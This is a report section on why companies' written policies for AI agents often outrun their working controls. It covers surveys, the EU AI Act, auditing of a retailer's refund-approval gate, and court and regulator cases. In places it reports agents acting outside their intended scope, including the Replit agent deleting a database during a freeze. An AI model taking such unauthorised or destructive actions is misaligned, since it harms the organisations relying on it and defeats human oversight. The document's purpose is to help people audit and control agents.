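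## The gap between written policy and working controls

The gap between policy and practice is the difference between the controls a company says it has and those it can show are working. Some of the companies that withdrew an agent because they couldn't diagnose its failure may well have had a policy requiring full records, but such a policy is easy to write and doesn't create the records.

### Four controls and the evidence for them

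To measure the gap, someone has to check each stated control for evidence that it operated over a particular period. Suppose the retailer's policy allows the refund agent only to read orders and request payments. The order and payment systems list what the agent's account can do. The policy holds if the list shows only those two permissions, but not if the account can also change customers' addresses, perhaps because an engineer copied it from one for support staff. If nobody can produce the list, the retailer doesn't know whether the policy holds, and it should count that as a gap too.

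Most other controls depend on four basic ones. An inventory lists every agent the company runs. Separate identities give each agent its own account, so that records show which agent did what. Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task needs. Authorisation at the moment of action means checking whether an agent may take a particular action when it tries to take it.

Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research firm, asked about all four in a survey for Cequence Security, which sells software for controlling agents. The 202 respondents were IT and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control* dates the report to August 2026. The last column below gives EMA's results as Infosecurity Magazine reported them:

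| Control | Typical policy | Evidence that it works | How it fails | EMA's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | "We keep a register of all AI agents" | A search of accounts and network traffic finds no unregistered agent | A team builds an agent and never registers it | 47% had no reliable inventory |
| Separate identities | "Each agent has its own account" | Every action in the logs leads to one agent | Two agents share a password, or one uses an employee's login | 54.5% required and enforced this, and 32.2% required it without consistently enforcing it |
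| Least privilege | "Agents get only the access they need" | The agent has used all its permissions recently, and its task needs each of them | An engineer copies a staff account, or a task ends and the access stays | 32.7% did this |
| Authorisation at the moment of action | "Agents act only within their authority" | A forbidden test request fails and leaves a record | The system checks permissions only when someone sets up the agent | 34.2% did this |

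The identity figures are the survey's best evidence of a gap, because the same people reported both the rule and the failure to enforce it, and security leaders have little reason to invent such a failure. Of the organisations that required separate identities, 37% (32.2 out of 86.7) didn't consistently enforce the requirement.

Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* reports that 94% of respondents were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% gave agents the least access necessary. Even if everyone in the 33% was confident, at least 61% of respondents were confident without limiting access in this way.

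According to TechInformed, the 94% includes those who were only "somewhat" confident, and 38% of respondents gave agents broad access but reviewed it periodically. Someone who had just finished a review might reasonably be somewhat confident. But broad access is usually more than the task needs, so the reviews explain only part of the contradiction.

The inventory figure may overstate the problem. TechInformed describes the missing item as an "automated, centralized inventory", so a company with an accurate spreadsheet would count as having none. The 34.2% for authorisation is easier to interpret, since another 38% relied on periodic policy reviews and 21% on permissions that stayed in place. A random sample of 202 would give each of these figures a margin of error of six or seven percentage points.

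Many of the organisations would struggle to prove that any of the four controls worked. About 46% couldn't easily produce a complete record of what a particular agent had done in the past 30 days. An agent had acted outside its intended scope at 65% of them, including 36% that caught the action before it did material harm and 29% that reported a measurable effect on the organisation.

### Larger surveys, vaguer questions

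Other surveys have more respondents, but most measure something less precise than a control. Deloitte surveyed 3,235 business and technology leaders in 24 countries and found that 21% had a "mature" governance model for agents. Its examples of mature governance include clear limits on what agents may decide, real-time monitoring and audit trails. The other 79% lack something important, but a company that calls its governance immature isn't claiming to do more than it does. The figure therefore measures how common weak controls are, without showing how often they fall short of company policy.

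*87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey by the research firm Vanson Bourne of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Of these, 87% wanted a better way to approve, monitor and control AI. More than half reported that the AI their teams used could act without routine review or finish whole processes without approval. These figures don't cover AI agents alone, because the questions asked about five kinds of AI, including robotic process automation, which is conventional software that repeats fixed steps and is supposed to run unattended.

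Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) comes closer to comparing belief with fact. Of its 418 respondents, 68% were highly confident that they could see all their agents, yet 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, so at least half must be in both groups. Some of them may have become confident because they found unknown agents, which could be a sign that their searches work. This explanation is weaker for the 41% who, according to The Paypers, had found unknown agents several times.

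The same survey found that 66% had clear guardrails defining what agents may do. When an agent went beyond its scope, only 11% blocked the action automatically. Another 38% required a person's approval, which also stops the action if the agent has to wait for an answer. A further 24% required only a log entry, so their limit on the agent's scope is a written rule whose violations are recorded.

Survey results also depend on the respondent's role. In Veeam's *The Data & AI Trust Gap* (2026), a survey of 600 senior leaders, 65% of chief executives thought their organisation had a complete and reliable inventory of its AI, compared with 52% of chief information officers and 44% of chief information security officers, who work more closely with the systems.

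Veeam doesn't match executives with security officers from the same company, so some of the difference could reflect differences between their companies. Security officers may also emphasise problems to get a larger budget. But Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) found a similar difference on another question. Of 292 executives, 65% considered their organisation's AI policies very clear, compared with 43% of 492 office workers. A company that wants to know whether its policy works should ask the people who are supposed to follow it and check their answers against the logs.

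### What companies disclose

*Responsible AI in practice* (2026), from the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, deserves more weight than a study that relies on a vendor's questionnaire. It draws on annual reports, policies and other public documents from 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. A language model searched each company's documents for answers to the same set of questions and recorded only those stated explicitly. People checked at least 10% of the sample, and the companies could correct or add to their entries.

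| What the company reported | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| An AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% |
| Oversight by the board or a committee | 40% |
| A team or other resource for AI governance | 31% |
| A way to trace ethical effects to a responsible person or organisation | 15.4% |
| A policy that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4% |
| A formal register of AI models | 2.7% |

Companies were much more likely to report a strategy than a way to carry it out. Only about 80 of the 2,972 companies reported a register, the closest item in the study to an inventory of agents. Even among the 836 companies that reported assessing the impact of their AI, fewer than three in ten also reported a policy on human oversight.

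The study still doesn't measure the gap directly. It covers all AI, not only agents, and a company may keep a register without publishing it. Annual reports routinely describe what boards do but rarely mention internal databases, which could account for much of the drop from 40% to 2.7%. Several items, including human oversight, are themselves policies, and public documents can't show whether anyone follows them.

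The researchers recorded missing answers as "insufficient information" to avoid treating silence as proof of absence. Summaries tend to lose this distinction. The study found that 72% of companies did not report any impact assessment of their AI, but a Thomson Reuters article states that 72% "conduct no AI impact assessments".

The study also mistakenly gives two figures, 13% and 28.7%, for the share of companies that follow a formal AI governance framework. The 13% is almost certainly right, because the study's next paragraph says nearly nine in ten companies have made no such public commitment. The 28.7% figure also appears as the answer to a different question.

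The study's main advantage is that its researchers chose the companies and used the same questions to assess all of their documents. The sample favours large companies and sectors where AI poses more risk to workers, so it doesn't represent business as a whole. The Foundation wants more companies to take part in its survey, so it has some stake in the result, but it isn't selling a product that would close the gap. The study is good evidence that an outsider usually can't tell whether a large company controls its AI, but it doesn't show how many of those companies lack controls.

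### How far to trust the survey figures

Companies that sell agent controls sponsor nearly every survey of them. EMA's survey found too little authorisation at the moment of action, which the product of its sponsor, Cequence, provides. Token Security, which commissioned the Cloud Security Alliance survey, sells software that finds and manages machine and agent accounts. Okta, which reports that identity controls are inconsistent, sells identity management.

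The sponsor has an interest in which questions get asked and which answers reach the headline, though that doesn't make the answers false. In the press release carried by Global Security Mag, Cequence states that 31% of agent pilots "have been paused indefinitely, discontinued, or abandoned". According to TechInformed, however, EMA asked what had happened to *most* of the pilots that never reached production, and 31% of *respondents* chose one of those answers. The figure is therefore not an estimate of how many pilots failed.

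The word "incident" causes more trouble, because each survey defines it differently. Zenity (2026), another security vendor, sponsored a second Cloud Security Alliance survey, with 445 respondents. Its results can be set beside the others:

| Survey | What counted | Share reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| EMA for Cequence Security | Any out-of-scope action, including those caught before material harm | 65% |
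| Cloud Security Alliance for Token Security | An incident involving an agent, in the past year | 65% |
| Cloud Security Alliance with Zenity | A security incident involving an agent | Nearly half |
| Okta | Any AI-related security issue or close call, in the past year | 58% |

The 65% figures from the Token Security and EMA surveys don't confirm each other. In the Token Security survey, every organisation with an incident reported some material effect on the business. In EMA's, more than half of the 65% caught the problem in time. If the two surveys had measured the same thing, harmful incidents would have affected 65% of organisations in the first and 29% in the second.

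Survey results on confidence vary even more. Veeam found that 28% of leaders were confident they could detect agents operating outside approved limits, while Okta found that 95% of executives were confident they could detect AI acting outside its intended scope. In VentureBeat's *The AI governance mirage*, 56% of respondents were "very confident" they would detect a misbehaving model. The surveys reached different people and offered different answer choices, but a range of 28% to 95% is too wide to support any general claim about overconfidence.

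VentureBeat contrasts its 56% with the nearly one-third of respondents who had no systematic way to detect misbehaviour. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because the groups together make up less than 90% of the sample and might not overlap. Each topic in the survey had only 40 to 70 respondents, and VentureBeat calls the results directional.

These surveys may again overstate problems with agents if people who have had trouble are more likely to volunteer. They can also understate them, because a security leader may not want to admit a failure and a company without an inventory can't report what its unknown agents did. With errors in both directions, nobody can correct the figures by simply adjusting them up or down.

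### The case that the gap is smaller than it looks

Many of the "agents" in these surveys may not be agents. In VentureBeat's *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up*, a summary of surveys from June 2026, 71% of 101 respondents said that a quarter or fewer of their deployed agents could complete multi-step work on their own. Only 10% said that most of their agents could. Sinequa's *The State of Enterprise Agentic AI in 2026* (2026), from another vendor, found that 51% of respondents had agents in live use but only 24% had deployed anything that qualified as a true agent. Okta's survey question listed Microsoft Copilot, which mostly works alongside a person, as an example of an autonomous agent.

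A chatbot that drafts answers for an employee to read doesn't need a check on payments, because it can't make any. A company with 39 chatbots and one refund agent might have excellent controls on the refund agent and still report that most of its agents have no authorisation check at the moment of action. EMA's sample also included organisations that were only evaluating agents, and these had less to control.

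Companies also seem to keep agents away from their riskiest work. In a Harvard Business Review survey reported by Fortune (2025), 43% of respondents trusted agents with only limited or routine tasks, and 39% restricted them to supervised or less important work. Only 13% of the Cloud Security Alliance's respondents ran fully autonomous agents. Ordinary controls can help too. If the retailer's payment system rejects any refund above the order price, the agent can't overpay by that route, even if its other permissions are broad.

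These are good reasons to doubt the size of the gap, but not its existence. A chatbot that can read every customer's record can disclose one, so it needs least-privilege access even if it never takes an action. Surveys of companies also count a company with one agent the same as a company with 500. If the 10% of companies with mostly true agents are the heaviest users, they could account for a large share of what agents do.

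Two incidents show that the gap exists, independent of the surveys. Replit's agent deleted a database during a freeze that no software enforced, and Amazon confirmed that an engineer's role at AWS had broader access than expected. In EMA's figures, 37% of companies didn't consistently enforce their own identity rule, which suggests that such cases are common. A reliable percentage would require an audit of the permissions and logs of a random sample of companies, and nobody has published one yet.

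### Why controls fall behind

Pressure to move fast is the most obvious cause. Veeam found that 83% of chief executives felt pressure to speed up their AI and data work. Fierce Network's *AI governance gap widens as enterprises race to deploy agentic AI* reports an IBM survey of 2,000 technology leaders, 70% of whom thought teams were deploying AI faster than IT could track it. An inventory that depends on teams registering their own agents will fall behind under these conditions, even if everybody intends to register them later.

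Slow approval also gives people a reason to avoid the official route. About half of the workers in Okta's survey had used AI tools without permission. Of these, 57% blamed an approval process that was too slow or difficult. Only 6% hadn't known they needed approval, so explaining the policy again would achieve little.

In the Vanson Bourne survey, 87% of respondents wanted faster authorisation for AI projects, and 91% of that group also wanted more effective approval, monitoring and control. Companies can have both if software does more of the checking. A committee that meets once a month is slow and reviews only a description of the agent, whereas a software gate checks each payment the agent tries to make and allows or blocks it in a fraction of a second.

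Split ownership is another cause, but Veeam's evidence for it is weaker than its headline, "Nobody owns agentic AI risk". Nearly nine in ten leaders named a single function as responsible for what agents do, though their answers differed between companies: 35% named an AI or innovation executive, 29% the technology or engineering function, 14% the data function and 11% the chief information security officer. Help Net Security's *Only 7% of companies are ready for the AI agents they deployed* interprets this as a sign that nobody is clearly in charge, but companies can each have a clear owner and still differ over which function it is.

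Veeam also reports that confidence in detecting misbehaving agents was 47% lower where several functions shared responsibility. Only 7% of respondents, about 42 people, were in that position, so the comparison is weak evidence. IBM's survey is more relevant, since two-thirds of the technology leaders it surveyed were responsible for results in systems they didn't fully control. At the retailer, the customer-service manager might own the refund policy while another department controls the agent's permissions, so the manager could quickly rewrite the policy but couldn't remove any of those permissions.

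Agents often run with an employee's permissions because this is the quickest way to get them working. An agent running under a developer's login can immediately reach everything it needs, along with everything else the developer can reach. Companies give employees more access than they use and rely on their judgement not to misuse it. An agent with the same access can try far more actions in an hour than the developer could, and if the log shows only the developer's name, reviewers can't tell from it whether the developer or the agent took a given action.

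Survey estimates of how often AI agents share credentials vary widely. In EMA's survey, 3% of respondents said their agents shared or inherited credentials, but VentureBeat found that 69% of companies let at least some agents share them. The two questions probably differed. A company that gives most of its agents separate accounts and lets a few share one could be counted in VentureBeat's figure but not in EMA's.

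VentureBeat also reports that 47 of 74 companies with any shared credentials (63.5%) had a security incident or near-miss, compared with nine of 22 (40.9%) where every agent had its own limited identity. With so few companies, a difference this large would appear by chance between 6% and 10% of the time, depending on the test. Companies with more agents may also be more likely both to share credentials and to have incidents. Separate identities are still worth having because they let the retailer switch off one agent without stopping the others.

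Abandoned pilots leave access behind because the budget and team go when the project ends, and removing the agent's account is nobody's job. Cequence states that many stalled pilots kept working credentials but gives no number. The Cloud Security Alliance found that only 21% of organisations had a formal process for retiring agents and 19% were highly confident that they retired them fully, while 68% reviewed agents' permissions. A review won't catch a forgotten agent that isn't in the inventory, so retiring agents depends on keeping the inventory complete.

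Finally, controls cost money every month, while a policy costs little once written. Suppose the retailer has 40 agents, each with access to six systems. Checking 240 sets of permissions at 15 minutes each takes 60 hours, so quarterly reviews take 240 hours a year, even though the policy sentence requiring them took only a few minutes to write. The benefit of a successful review is also hard to see, because the loss it prevents never happens.

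Maintenance is therefore easy to skip. Most organisations in EMA's survey limited agents' connections to an approved list of outside tools and data sources, but of those, only 49% had a dedicated team that regularly maintained and audited the list. Size seems to help, since 70% of companies with revenue above $5 billion in the Vanson Bourne survey wanted better controls, compared with 90% of smaller ones. Security, governance and compliance was the most common area of heavy AI investment in that survey, at 47%, so unwillingness to pay doesn't fully explain the gap.

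### Unused policies and ineffective controls

Sociologists studied this problem long before AI agents existed. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argued that many formal structures exist because society expects organisations to have them. Adopting them brings legitimacy and resources, whether or not they help with the work. An organisation can then keep these structures separate from what its staff do each day, which the paper calls decoupling.

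The retailer might write an AI policy because its bank asks for one. The document satisfies the bank, but the refund agent works as it did before. This can happen without any dishonesty, because whoever wrote the policy may believe that the engineers will implement it, while the engineers may never have seen it.

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, reconsidered the idea because organisations now face more pressure to match their practices to their policies. They distinguish policies that an organisation doesn't carry out from practices that it does carry out but that have little connection with their goal. The four basic controls can fail in both ways:

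| Control | The policy isn't carried out | The practice doesn't achieve its aim |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Nobody has updated the register for a year | The register lists every agent but not who can stop it |
| Separate identities | Several agents share one password | Each agent has its own account, and all the accounts have the same broad access |
| Least privilege | The agent has a copy of a supervisor's access | The agent can only request refunds, and it requests them for thieves |
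| Authorisation at the moment of action | Nobody has connected the gate | The gate checks every payment against a "confirmed" field that the agent fills in |

Surveys such as EMA's mostly measure the problems in the middle column, so a company could answer yes to every question and still have all the problems in the last column. Sinch found that companies with mature guardrails withdrew agents at least as often as others. This is consistent with that possibility, but better detection could explain it equally well.

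Forrester's *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?* describes a related difficulty with agents bought from other companies. The buyer gets a description of what the agent can do and claims about its behaviour, but no evidence of how it produces that behaviour. The buyer can carry out every check in its policy and still not know whether the agent should have the access it has.

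The two problems need different tests. To find a policy that nobody carries out, the retailer can check settings and logs to see whether the gate is connected and when someone last updated the register. A review of settings won't reveal a control that doesn't work, so the retailer has to try to defeat it, for example by having a tester log in to a dummy customer's account and ask for a refund to a new card to see whether the gate blocks it.

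Outside pressure can turn the first problem into the second. Suppose the bank now asks whether the retailer reviews every agent's permissions each quarter. The retailer can answer yes whether its reviewer spends 60 hours on the 240 sets of permissions or clicks through them all in an hour.

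## What laws, standards and auditors ask a company to prove

The bank could ask which agent permissions the retailer's last review removed, rather than whether the retailer reviews them. The retailer can answer only if someone did the review. Laws, standards and auditors ask for proof both that a control exists and that someone carried it out. Fewer laws apply to a refund agent than the retailer might expect.

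### Who has to prove what

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, distinguishes between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system and supplies or uses it under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its work, so a company that buys a finished agent is a deployer. The retailer connected a bought model to its own payment system, so it is probably also the provider of the resulting agent. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties.

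The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) warn that a deployer can unintentionally become a provider by changing an ordinary system's purpose to a high-risk one. High-risk is the Act's strictest class of permitted uses. If the retailer used its refund agent to rank job applicants, it would take on the provider's duties for that use.

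### The EU's requirements for high-risk uses

The law's current wording is on the European Commission's *Article 12*, *Article 14* and *Article 26* pages. Articles 12 and 14 govern how a provider builds the system, and Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties.

| Subject | What the law requires | What a deployer could show |
|---|---|---|
| Records | The system can log events automatically throughout its life, and the deployer keeps the logs it controls for at least six months | A complete log from five months ago |
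| Human oversight | The people in charge can understand the system's limits, override it and stop it safely, and they have the competence, training, authority and support to do so | Who they are, what they may refuse, and the result of a test stop |
| Monitoring | The deployer follows the provider's instructions, suspends the system if it may present a serious enough risk, and reports serious incidents immediately | Alarms, what staff did about them, and any reports |
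| Notice | Employers tell workers before using the system at work, and deployers tell people when it makes or helps make decisions about them | The notices and their dates |

These duties have gaps. Article 12 lists the minimum contents of a log only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. For other uses, the log has to help people spot risks and monitor the system, so a company could argue that a log without the gate's decisions is enough. If the agent's vendor holds the logs, the deployer may have no duty to keep them. Six months is also too short for an annual audit, because a company that deletes its logs on schedule will have none from the first half of the year.

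Article 14 requires that overseers be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system. It doesn't specify what share of errors they must catch, so overseers as inattentive as Anthropic's paid testers might still comply.

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

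High-risk systems already in use on those dates stay exempt until their design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. It's debatable whether a new model alone counts as a significant change, so a company that replaces its agent's model every few months shouldn't rely on the exemption.

### Which agents fall outside the high-risk class

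Annex III covers eight areas, including employment, education and essential services, but only the uses it lists within those areas are high-risk. It doesn't list issuing retail refunds, writing code or filing expenses, so many of the agents that companies run today fall outside the high-risk class.

The European Commission's *Essential Services* page classifies an agent as high-risk if it decides whether someone gets unemployment benefit or scores a person's credit for a mortgage. It excludes systems that handle complaints after a loan decision and systems that decide whether a health insurance claim is valid and how much to pay, so the classification doesn't depend on how much money is involved.

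Having a person approve each decision doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class, because the class depends on what the provider intends the system to do. Splitting the work between several agents doesn't either. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, linked agents that together serve a high-risk purpose count as one system. An agent advertised for any kind of office work may also be high-risk, unless its vendor clearly and consistently excludes the high-risk uses. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

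The retailer's refund agent is almost certainly not high-risk under the EU AI Act, but an AI monitor built to control it could be. Annex III includes AI systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance, which could cover a monitor that scores how carefully each supervisor checks refunds.

One duty does apply to the refund agent already. Since 2 August 2026, providers of AI systems that deal directly with people have had to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* gives a customer-service chatbot as an example and puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company can meet this duty without showing that the agent's $200 limit works.

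### Guidance for agents in Singapore and the United States

Voluntary guidance covers the controls on a refund agent more directly. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. Under the framework, companies should choose suitable tasks and limit an agent's autonomy, tools and data before deploying it. They should also define when a person must approve an action, as the retailer does with its $200 limit. Finally, they should test the agent, control which services it can reach, and give users enough information and training to use it responsibly.

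The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to support industry standards, open protocols and research on agents' security and identity. That month NIST also published a concept paper on how companies could identify agents and authorise and record their actions. The paper asked for comments and set no requirements.

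The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises US brokerages, warns in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (December 2025) that agents may act beyond their intended authority and that their many steps can make a result hard to explain. It suggests that firms consider monitoring what agents can access, deciding where a person should be involved, tracking agents' actions and restricting their behaviour.

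| Source | Status | Does it apply to the refund agent? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Almost certainly not |
| EU AI Act, notice that people are dealing with AI | Binding since August 2026 | Yes, if the retailer serves customers in the EU |
| Singapore's framework | Voluntary | Only if the retailer adopts it |
| NIST's work on agents | Voluntary | Only if the retailer adopts it |
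| FINRA's report | Guidance, although FINRA's rules on supervision bind brokerages | No |

A contract can make voluntary guidance compulsory, for instance if the retailer's bank requires the retailer to follow Singapore's framework. A customer might also ask for a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. The certificate covers the management system, so the customer needs separate evidence that a particular gate blocks payments.

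### How an auditor would test the $200 rule

An auditor first checks whether a control's design would work if everyone followed it, and then whether the control did work over a period. In SOC 2, the common American type of report on technology companies' controls, a Type 1 report covers the design on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers operation over several months.

To test the design, the auditor could try to get refunds past a copy of the retailer's gate. The copy should block a $240 refund without approval, and also the second of two $120 refunds on one order. The auditor would also switch off the approval system to see whether payments stop. A gate that checked only single payments would miss the split refund, so its design would fail even if it had applied its rule perfectly all year, and the auditor would have little reason to test its operation.

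To test operation from January to June, the auditor needs records. At 200 large refunds a day, the test might look like this:

| Part of the test | For the $200 rule |
|---|---|
| Population | Every order with refunds totalling more than $200 in the period, about 36,000 |
| Sample | 60 of these orders, which the auditor picks at random |
| Evidence | The order's entries in the payment ledger, the gate's decision, the approval with its amount, time and supervisor, and a list of who could approve refunds that day |
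| Exception | Nobody approved the refund, the approval came after the payment or covered less than the total, the approver had no authority, or nobody can find the record |
| Not an exception | A supervisor approved $240 on an item delivered 45 days earlier. The approval rule worked, and the mistake belongs in the test of the 30-day rule |

The auditor has to sample refunds from the payment ledger. If the retailer provides a list of approvals instead, every refund on it will have an approval. A list from the gate would leave out any payment that bypassed it. The auditor should also compare the ledger with the bank statements, in case the ledger is incomplete.

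If all 60 sampled orders have valid approvals, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the 36,000 large refunds lacked one, but nearly 1,800 refunds could still lack valid approval. If one sampled order lacks a valid approval, the auditor can rule out only rates above about 8% at the same confidence level.

Since these records are digital, software can compare all 36,000 orders with the approvals and find every order that lacks one. The auditor would then use the sample to check that the records are true, for instance by finding out whether the named supervisor was at work that day and what the approval screen showed.

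Auditors can test fewer cases for the gate's own code because it behaves consistently. They can test each kind of case once, then look for evidence that nobody changed the code or its settings during the audit period. They can't rely on a single test of each kind of case for supervisors or the agent.

### When the model changes halfway through

Suppose the retailer replaces the agent's model on 1 April. If the gate takes its facts from the ledger and the approval system, the $200 rule hasn't changed, and the auditor can still use the gate's earlier test results.

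The agent still affects what reaches the gate. The new model might attach a refund to the wrong order, which would make the order's total too low, or write a more persuasive summary for the supervisor. Any control that relies on the agent's judgement, such as the size of a goodwill credit, now relies on a different system, so results from January are little evidence of how it works in May.

The auditor should therefore treat the periods before and after 1 April as separate populations. Splitting the 60 orders evenly would leave 30 in each, and finding no exceptions in 30 orders only rules out exception rates above about 10%. To keep the 5% limit for both models, the auditor needs 60 orders from each period. The auditor would also ask who approved the change, whether the retailer repeated its tests before 1 April, and whether the traces show the date the new model started answering.

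If the supplier changed the model without telling anyone, the retailer may not know where to divide the period, which is one reason to record the model version in every trace. If the first three months contain exceptions that the update fixed, the control still failed in those months, even if the result in May was good.

### When a company claims more than its controls can do

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the reduction afterwards. The airline's policy, explained on another page of its website, didn't allow this, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

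Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told the customer. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the customer had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. It found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal handles small claims, its decisions don't bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information. Even so, the retailer would have trouble arguing that its agent, rather than the company, is responsible for the agent's promises.

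*Amazon v. Perplexity*, filed in November 2025, concerns Perplexity's browser, Comet, which includes an agent that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. In March 2026, a federal judge in California granted a preliminary injunction, finding it likely that the agent had customers' permission to enter their accounts but not Amazon's permission. An appeals court put the injunction on hold that month. The judge didn't decide who pays when an agent makes a mistake, but the order suggests that a company whose agent works in someone else's system should check whether the system's owner allows it, even if the customer does.

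Regulators can also act against a company for describing its controls inaccurately, even if no customer has lost money. In January 2025, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled a case with Presto Automation, which sold an AI system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. According to the SEC, Presto had claimed that the system removed the need for people to take orders, although the vast majority of orders needed human help. Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings, and the SEC imposed no fine.

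The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, alleged that DoNotPay had advertised a "robot lawyer" without ever testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 under an order that became final in February 2025. The case suggests that a company needs evidence before it makes a claim about its AI.

If the retailer told investors that a person approves every refund above $200, it would have the reverse of Presto's problem. If the gate was disconnected for two weeks in May, about 2,800 large refunds went out without approval, and the statement was false no matter how clear the written policy was. The SEC would also have to show that the error mattered to investors, which may be hard when the company has billions in sales. A bank that had made human approval a condition of its contract wouldn't have to show that.

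### Do documentation duties improve control?

Critics of documentation duties argue that companies write the documents without changing what they do, as Meyer and Rowan's work on decoupling would predict. The European Union has accepted part of the complaint. The Omnibus describes the burden of complying with the AI Act as heavier than expected. It replaces a duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a duty to take measures that support their learning, and gives smaller companies a simplified form for technical documentation. But a heavy burden doesn't show that the documents are useless, and the Omnibus left Articles 12, 14 and 26 of the Act unchanged.

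More direct evidence comes from a New York City law that requires employers using certain hiring software to publish a yearly bias audit. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The law leaves employers to decide whether their software is covered, so outsiders can't tell how many of the other 373 broke it.

Supporters reply that nobody can test or repair a control without records. Some companies lacked the records to diagnose why their agent failed or to show what it did over a month. Evidence from financial reporting also supports the argument for documentation. Some small American companies don't need an outside auditor to examine their financial controls. Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption*, estimated that these companies lost more through weaknesses they didn't disclose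 or fix than they saved on audit fees. The estimate concerns accounting, and the companies it compares may differ in other ways. It is also stronger evidence for outside audits than for documentation, and Article 26 doesn't require deployers to have an outside audit.

The dispute is sharpest over human oversight, where a company can easily document training and job titles. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) compares checklists, which are simple but may not show much about whether oversight works, with tests of the people doing it, which take more work and depend on the setting. The retailer could keep a supervisor's training certificate, which shows that the supervisor attended a course, and also record how many of the invented bad refunds the supervisor caught. That count takes more effort to get, but the retailer can't produce it without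 running the control.
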